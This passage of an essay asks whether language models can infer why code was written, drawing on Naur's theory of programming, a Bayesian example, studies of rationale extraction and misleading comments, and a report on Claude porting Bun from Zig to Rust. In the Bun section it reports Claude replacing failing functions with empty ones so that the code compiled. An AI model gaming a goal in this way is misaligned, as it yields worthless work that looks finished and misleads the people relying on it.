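- The programmer can explain why each part of the program is as it is, including the 3.
- The programmer can respond well to a demand for change. If the caller's limit falls to 5 seconds, the programmer knows to reduce the attempts to two.

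Naur's main example is a compiler written by one group of programmers, A, which another group, B, wanted to extend to a slightly larger language. Group B had the full annotated program and extensive written discussion of its design, and could ask group A for advice. Even so, several of group B's major proposals ignored facilities already built into the compiler and added patches that would have ruined its simplicity. Members of group A spotted this at once and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing design. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without group A's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

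Naur argued that changing a program well requires seeing how a new demand resembles something the program already does. He thought nobody can write down criteria for such resemblances, just as nobody can for resemblances between faces or tunes. Following rules also takes intelligence, and if that intelligence consisted of more rules, there would be no end to them. A new programmer therefore has to learn the theory by working alongside people who have it, much like learning a musical instrument. Naur called a program dead once the team that has its theory breaks up, even if computers still run it. He considered it "strictly impossible" to re-establish the theory from documents alone, and advised new teams to start afresh.

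### Does the argument apply to language models?

If Naur is right, language models seem unlikely to understand why code was written. A model that has only a program and its documents is in the position group B would have been in without group A's advice. It has never watched people use the program or helped to repair it during a breakdown. Bender and Koller's argument about communicative intent supports the same conclusion, but Naur's compiler example is harder to dismiss in one respect, because group B already knew what programs mean.

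Naur's argument about criteria, however, was directed at people who thought that programmers work by following rules, and it doesn't rule out a learner that picks up resemblances in some other way. Neural networks have learned from examples to recognise faces, although nobody has written down what makes two photographs show the same person. Knowledge that nobody can state as rules may therefore still be learnable if the examples contain the right information.

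In the compiler example, the documentation discussed at length the facilities that group B overlooked, so group B had the information but failed to use it. A reader who had studied thousands of compilers might have noticed what they missed. The example is also an anecdote, either from Naur's own experience or from someone he had spoken to.

Naur defines having a theory by what someone can do. If a model could explain a program, justify its parts and modify it as well as the people who wrote it, his definition would give no reason to deny that it has the theory. He also says that a theory is "inextricably bound to human beings", but he gives little argument for this beyond the claim about criteria. A more modest version of his claim is easier to defend, namely that documents leave out much of what their readers need, and how much a reader can recover depends on what else the reader knows.

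### Inferring a reason with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how the reader's other knowledge comes in. It gives the probability of a reason *R* after some evidence *E*:

$$P(R \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(E)}.$$

Suppose a reader of `fetch` is weighing the two explanations for the 3 from the previous section, habit and the caller's 10-second limit. The numbers in this table are invented:

| | Habit | Time limit |
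|---|---|---|
| Probability before seeing the 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability that the developer picks 3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Probability of later changing the limit and the attempts together | 0.02 | 0.9 |

Developers who act from habit might also pick 5 or 10, so the 3 slightly favours the time limit:

$$P(\text{time limit} \mid 3) = \frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.6} \approx 0.29.$$

Habit is still more than twice as likely. The reader then looks through the project's history and finds a commit, which is a recorded set of changes to the code. In it, someone changed the caller's limit and the number of attempts together. Taking the 0.29 as the new starting point gives

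$$\frac{0.29 \times 0.9}{0.29 \times 0.9 + 0.71 \times 0.02} \approx 0.95.$$

The commit is much stronger evidence than the code. It is 45 times as likely under one explanation as under the other, while the ratio for the 3 in the code is only 1.7.

All of these numbers depend on facts beyond the rules of Python. The 0.8 and the 0.6 describe developers' habits. The 1 also depends on the server. If the server takes two seconds to refuse each request, three attempts take 13 seconds and only two fit within the limit, so a developer who had done the sum correctly would not have picked 3. The 0.02 depends on how the team works. If its developers often switch between templates that set both numbers, someone who never thinks about the limit will often change both at once. If this raises the 0.02 to 0.5, the final probability falls from 0.95 to 0.43.

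The calculation also compares only the explanations the reader has thought of. Some servers might block any client they have refused three times. That would explain the 3 as well as the caller's limit does, but a reader who has never dealt with such a server might not consider it.

A language model could have learned much of this background, because developers write a lot about retries, time limits and overloaded servers. The history of a private project would be unknown to it if that project was never in its training data. Whether it finds the reason for a particular 3 in the code may therefore depend more on which records it can read than on its general knowledge.

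### A change that depends on the reason

A right explanation could still be a lucky guess. It is more informative to ask for a change whose best form depends on the reason, and the useless wait at the end of `fetch` provides one. Without it, *n* refused attempts involve only *n* − 1 waits, which add up to

$$2^{n-1} - 1$$

seconds. Four attempts then take 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 seconds of waiting, the same as three attempts took before. One more attempt fits within the caller's limit:

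| Caller's limit | Most attempts with the last wait | Most attempts without it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 2 | 3 |
| 10 seconds | 3 | 4 |
| 20 seconds | 4 | 5 |

Suppose someone asks a model to remove the useless wait. The model could delete it and leave the 3 unchanged, which is fine if the developer chose 3 out of habit. But if the developer wanted as many attempts as the limit allows, the 3 should now be a 4. A good answer would remove the wait and mention that a fourth attempt now fits within the limit.

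The tester can then change the project's records to include a note that the server blocks clients after three refusals, which makes 3 the right number again. A model that proposes 4 in both cases is only filling the available time, and one that keeps 3 in both cases is only preserving the code. Changing the answer when the recorded reason changes is much better evidence of Naur's third ability than any explanation of the original function.

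A developer who had carefully added up the delays would probably have noticed that the last one achieves nothing, so its presence makes it a little more likely that the developer chose the delays out of habit.

### Reasons scattered through the records

*Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (Sun, Saha and colleagues, 2026) examined 63 commits from five widely used Java projects, along with the records linked to each. These included problem reports, code reviews and pull requests, which are proposals to change the code together with the discussion that follows. The study looked for nine kinds of information about the reasons for a change and found seven, though no single type of record covered them all. Commit messages mostly gave the goal of a change. Developers were more likely to explain why they needed it, and what alternatives they had considered,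 in problem reports and pull requests.

One of the changes removed support for ALPN from OkHttp, a library for making web requests. ALPN lets a program tell a server which protocols it can use. The commit message gave only the goal, "Dropping ALPN support". A comment in the code mentioned a bug in Android 4.4, and two problem reports described the crashes it caused. One of the reports also recorded possible workarounds. Someone who saw only the deleted lines could tell that support had been removed, but not that the reason was a bug in another company's software.

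Sun and colleagues then built Argus, a tool that uses a language model to pick out and summarise sentences about the goal, the need and the alternatives. They refined it on 13 of the commits and tested it on the other 50. Argus found 93.2% of the relevant sentences, but only 51.4% of the sentences it picked were relevant. The summaries still received good ratings for accuracy. Changing the language model affected how well Argus found the sentences, but affected the summaries much less when every model started from the same sentences. Finding the reason therefore seems harder for these models than summarising it.

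Twelve Java programmers also used the summaries to understand unfamiliar changes, 18 in all, and reported that they helped.

These results are good evidence that language models can collect reasons people have written down, but not that they can infer unwritten ones, because Argus works from existing sentences. The sample also makes success more likely, since these projects discuss their work in public and the researchers left out very large commits and those that bundled unrelated changes.

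Probes have not shown whether language models represent the reason a piece of code was written. Silva and colleagues predicted four facts from the hidden states of coding agents, all about whether the code works. To build a probe for purpose, researchers would need many examples of code written for a known reason, and projects seldom record the reason in one place.

### When comments and code disagree

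Names and comments are among the best clues to what developers intended, but they can be wrong or out of date. Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeCrash*, tested how much language models rely on them. The 1,279 questions came from CRUXEval and from LiveCodeBench, whose programs people had written to solve programming problems. The researchers altered the text of each program without changing its result, and asked 17 models to predict that result at once. The table shows the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points:

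| Alteration | CRUXEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral labels in place of the original names | 2.4 | 8.2 |
| False comments | 12.0 | 16.0 |
| Statements that print false messages | 12.3 | 15.0 |
| Plausible but false hints about the result | 7.1 | 17.8 |

Removing the names had little effect on CRUXEval scores because the benchmark's functions are already called `f`. The models did noticeably worse without names on LiveCodeBench, where the names are descriptive. Telling a model to ignore comments barely helped when it had to answer immediately. For example, false comments reduced GPT-4o's score on LiveCodeBench from 64.5% to 45.7%, and the instruction raised it only to 45.9%.

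Reasoning step by step made the models more resistant to false comments and hints. Across both sets of questions, false comments lowered accuracy by 15% in relative terms, down from 24% without such reasoning, and false hints lowered it by 6%, down from 20%. Lam and colleagues also tested three models trained to reason at length. Most of their scores hardly changed, but o3-mini lost 28 points to false hints on LiveCodeBench even in its high-effort setting. In one rare failure, QwQ-32B worked out the correct result, then repeatedly returned to the false hint, and finally produced "Hmm" more than 12,000 times.

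A model that follows the false comments is relying too much on the words around the program, which it could do without understanding the program's purpose. The experiment doesn't support the broader interpretation that models predict what the code seems meant to do instead of what it does, because the false comments were generic statements that contradicted the code and didn't together describe any purpose a developer might have had. That interpretation resembles Bogomolov and Zharov's untested explanation of why models tend to predict that tests pass. Most of the models date from 2024, and the strong results of most reasoning models suggest that later systems would have less trouble with false comments.

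A model that understood the code's purpose would treat a disagreement between a comment and the code as a sign that one of them may be wrong. Suppose a comment in `fetch` reads "four attempts, to fit the caller's 10 seconds", but the function makes three. A test like CodeCrash would rightly mark any answer other than three wrong. For someone maintaining the program, however, the comment may be right and the code wrong, since four attempts do fit once the useless wait is removed. To test whether a model understands the code's purpose, we would have to ask it whether the comment or the code needs correcting.

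### Translating Bun from Zig to Rust

In May 2026, Sumner used a pre-release version of the language model Claude Fable 5 to translate all of Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust (*Rewriting Bun in Rust*, 2026). Bun is a large, widely used program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and develops Claude, so he has an interest in the result.

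The original version of Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. About 64 copies of Claude worked at a time, some translating and others looking for mistakes in the translations. After 11 days, the Rust version passed Bun's whole test suite on every platform, and nobody had skipped or deleted a test. On one version of Linux, the suite contains 60,624 tests and makes almost 1.39 million checks. Willison (2026), a software developer, later found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. This supports Sumner's report that Claude Code now runs on the translated Bun.

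The port is impressive evidence about behaviour, but Sumner planned it so that the model would need to know very little about purpose. He wanted the Rust code to look like a mechanical translation, with as few changes in behaviour as possible. A faithful translation of `fetch` would make three attempts and keep the useless wait, whatever the reason for the 3. Bun's developers also stayed in charge and could still understand the code because it closely resembled the original. In Naur's terms the program never died, so the port didn't test whether a model could revive one.

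Some of the work did require inferences about design. Zig leaves programmers to decide when to free each piece of memory and doesn't require them to write down the convention they follow. Rust requires many of these decisions to be explicit so that the compiler can check them. Before the translation began, Claude traced how Bun used every field of its data structures and proposed how long each one should last, which meant inferring an unstated rule from what the code does. Such a rule is still easier to verify than the reason for a 3, because the compiler and the tests can catch many wrong answers.

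Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port and broke because of it, and reports that the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, a line of Zig checked a condition and also added a file to a list. The Rust line looked almost identical, but Rust leaves such checks out of the finished program, so Bun stopped adding the file.

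Another regression involved a number much like the 3 in `fetch`. The Zig code stored long file names in blocks of 2,048. The port used 64, which a comment described as temporary, but the value stayed. This cut the number of names Bun could store from about 8.4 million to 270,272, which was too few for some real projects. The 2,048 served a purpose that the tests evidently didn't cover.

The port also failed one test because it could handle more nesting than the original. The test gave Bun a settings file with 25,000 tables nested inside one another, and required it to report an error instead of crashing. The Rust version needed less memory for each level of nesting, so it read the file without an error. Someone who knew only the required behaviour might have added an artificial limit to bring the error back, but if they knew that the test was there to prevent crashes, they could have used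 a more deeply nested file instead.

Claude also missed the purpose of an instruction. When Sumner wanted every component to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty ones. The code compiled, but the resulting port would have been worthless. Sumner had to tell the copies of Claude reviewing the code to reject such workarounds.

Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, objected that the same tests had missed many bugs in the Zig version, so passing them is weak evidence that the Rust version is correct. Kelley leads the Zig project and is no more neutral than Sumner, but the regressions support him on this point. Even a flawless test suite would contain little information about the code's purpose, because a test records what developers wanted in a particular case but usually not why.

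Researchers could run a more revealing experiment, modelled on Naur's compiler example, by giving a model an unfamiliar program with all its documents and asking it to add a feature. The original developers would then judge whether the change uses the existing design or works around it, without knowing whether a person or a model wrote the code.

### Invented, guessed and missing reasons

A language model can produce a convincing reason for almost any line of code, whether or not it is the real one. Its training data may make wrong reasons more likely, because developers sometimes write a comment to explain a number they chose deliberately but rarely write one to say they chose a number out of habit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that developers explain a 3 half the time when they chose it because of a time limit, and one time in 20 when they chose it out of habit. By the earlier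 figures, the time limit is the reason for 29% of all 3s but 81% of the 3s with an explanation. A model that learned about reasons from comments could then name the time limit far too often, even if every comment it trained on was true.

Explanations are also hard to score. In *Can LLMs Extract Architectural Design Decisions from Source Code Commits?*, Karan et al. (2026) chose 30 commits whose developers had clearly documented the design decision behind them, and had four models reconstruct each decision. One criterion is whether the model explains why the developers made the change, but an invented reason could satisfy it. The researchers also measure how similar each answer is to the developers' own account, which can be misleading too. For example, "three attempts, to stay within the caller's limit" and "three attempts, to avoid overloading the server" share much of their wording but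 give different reasons.

Asking models for probabilities would expose some invented reasons. About 30% of the reasons to which a model assigns a probability of 0.3 should be correct. A model that states the time limit as fact when its only evidence is the 3 is overconfident, even if the time limit is the reason.

Human maintainers also have to guess why code was written. Naur expected that a new team would probably arrive at a different theory from the original team's. A programmer who saw only `fetch` and shared the assumptions above could do no better than 0.29, so it would be unfair to expect more of a model. To compare them fairly, we would give both the same records and ask how confident each is. Sun and colleagues' study doesn't make this comparison, because the programmers judged how useful the summaries were instead of trying to find the reasons themselves, as Argus did.

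Some reasons left no trace, and no amount of training will recover them. Developers may forget their reasons or justify what was only a habit, so even their answers are an imperfect standard. Often, though, a maintainer needs to know only what depends on the number now. Even if the developer picked 3 out of habit, it keeps `fetch` within the caller's 10 seconds, and a model can work that out by reading the two programs. The history matters more when the code doesn't show what depends on the number. If the server blocks clients after three refusals, nothing in `fetch` or its caller shows that a fourth attempt is dangerous, and a maintainer has to find this in a record, ask someone who knows, or learn it from the server.
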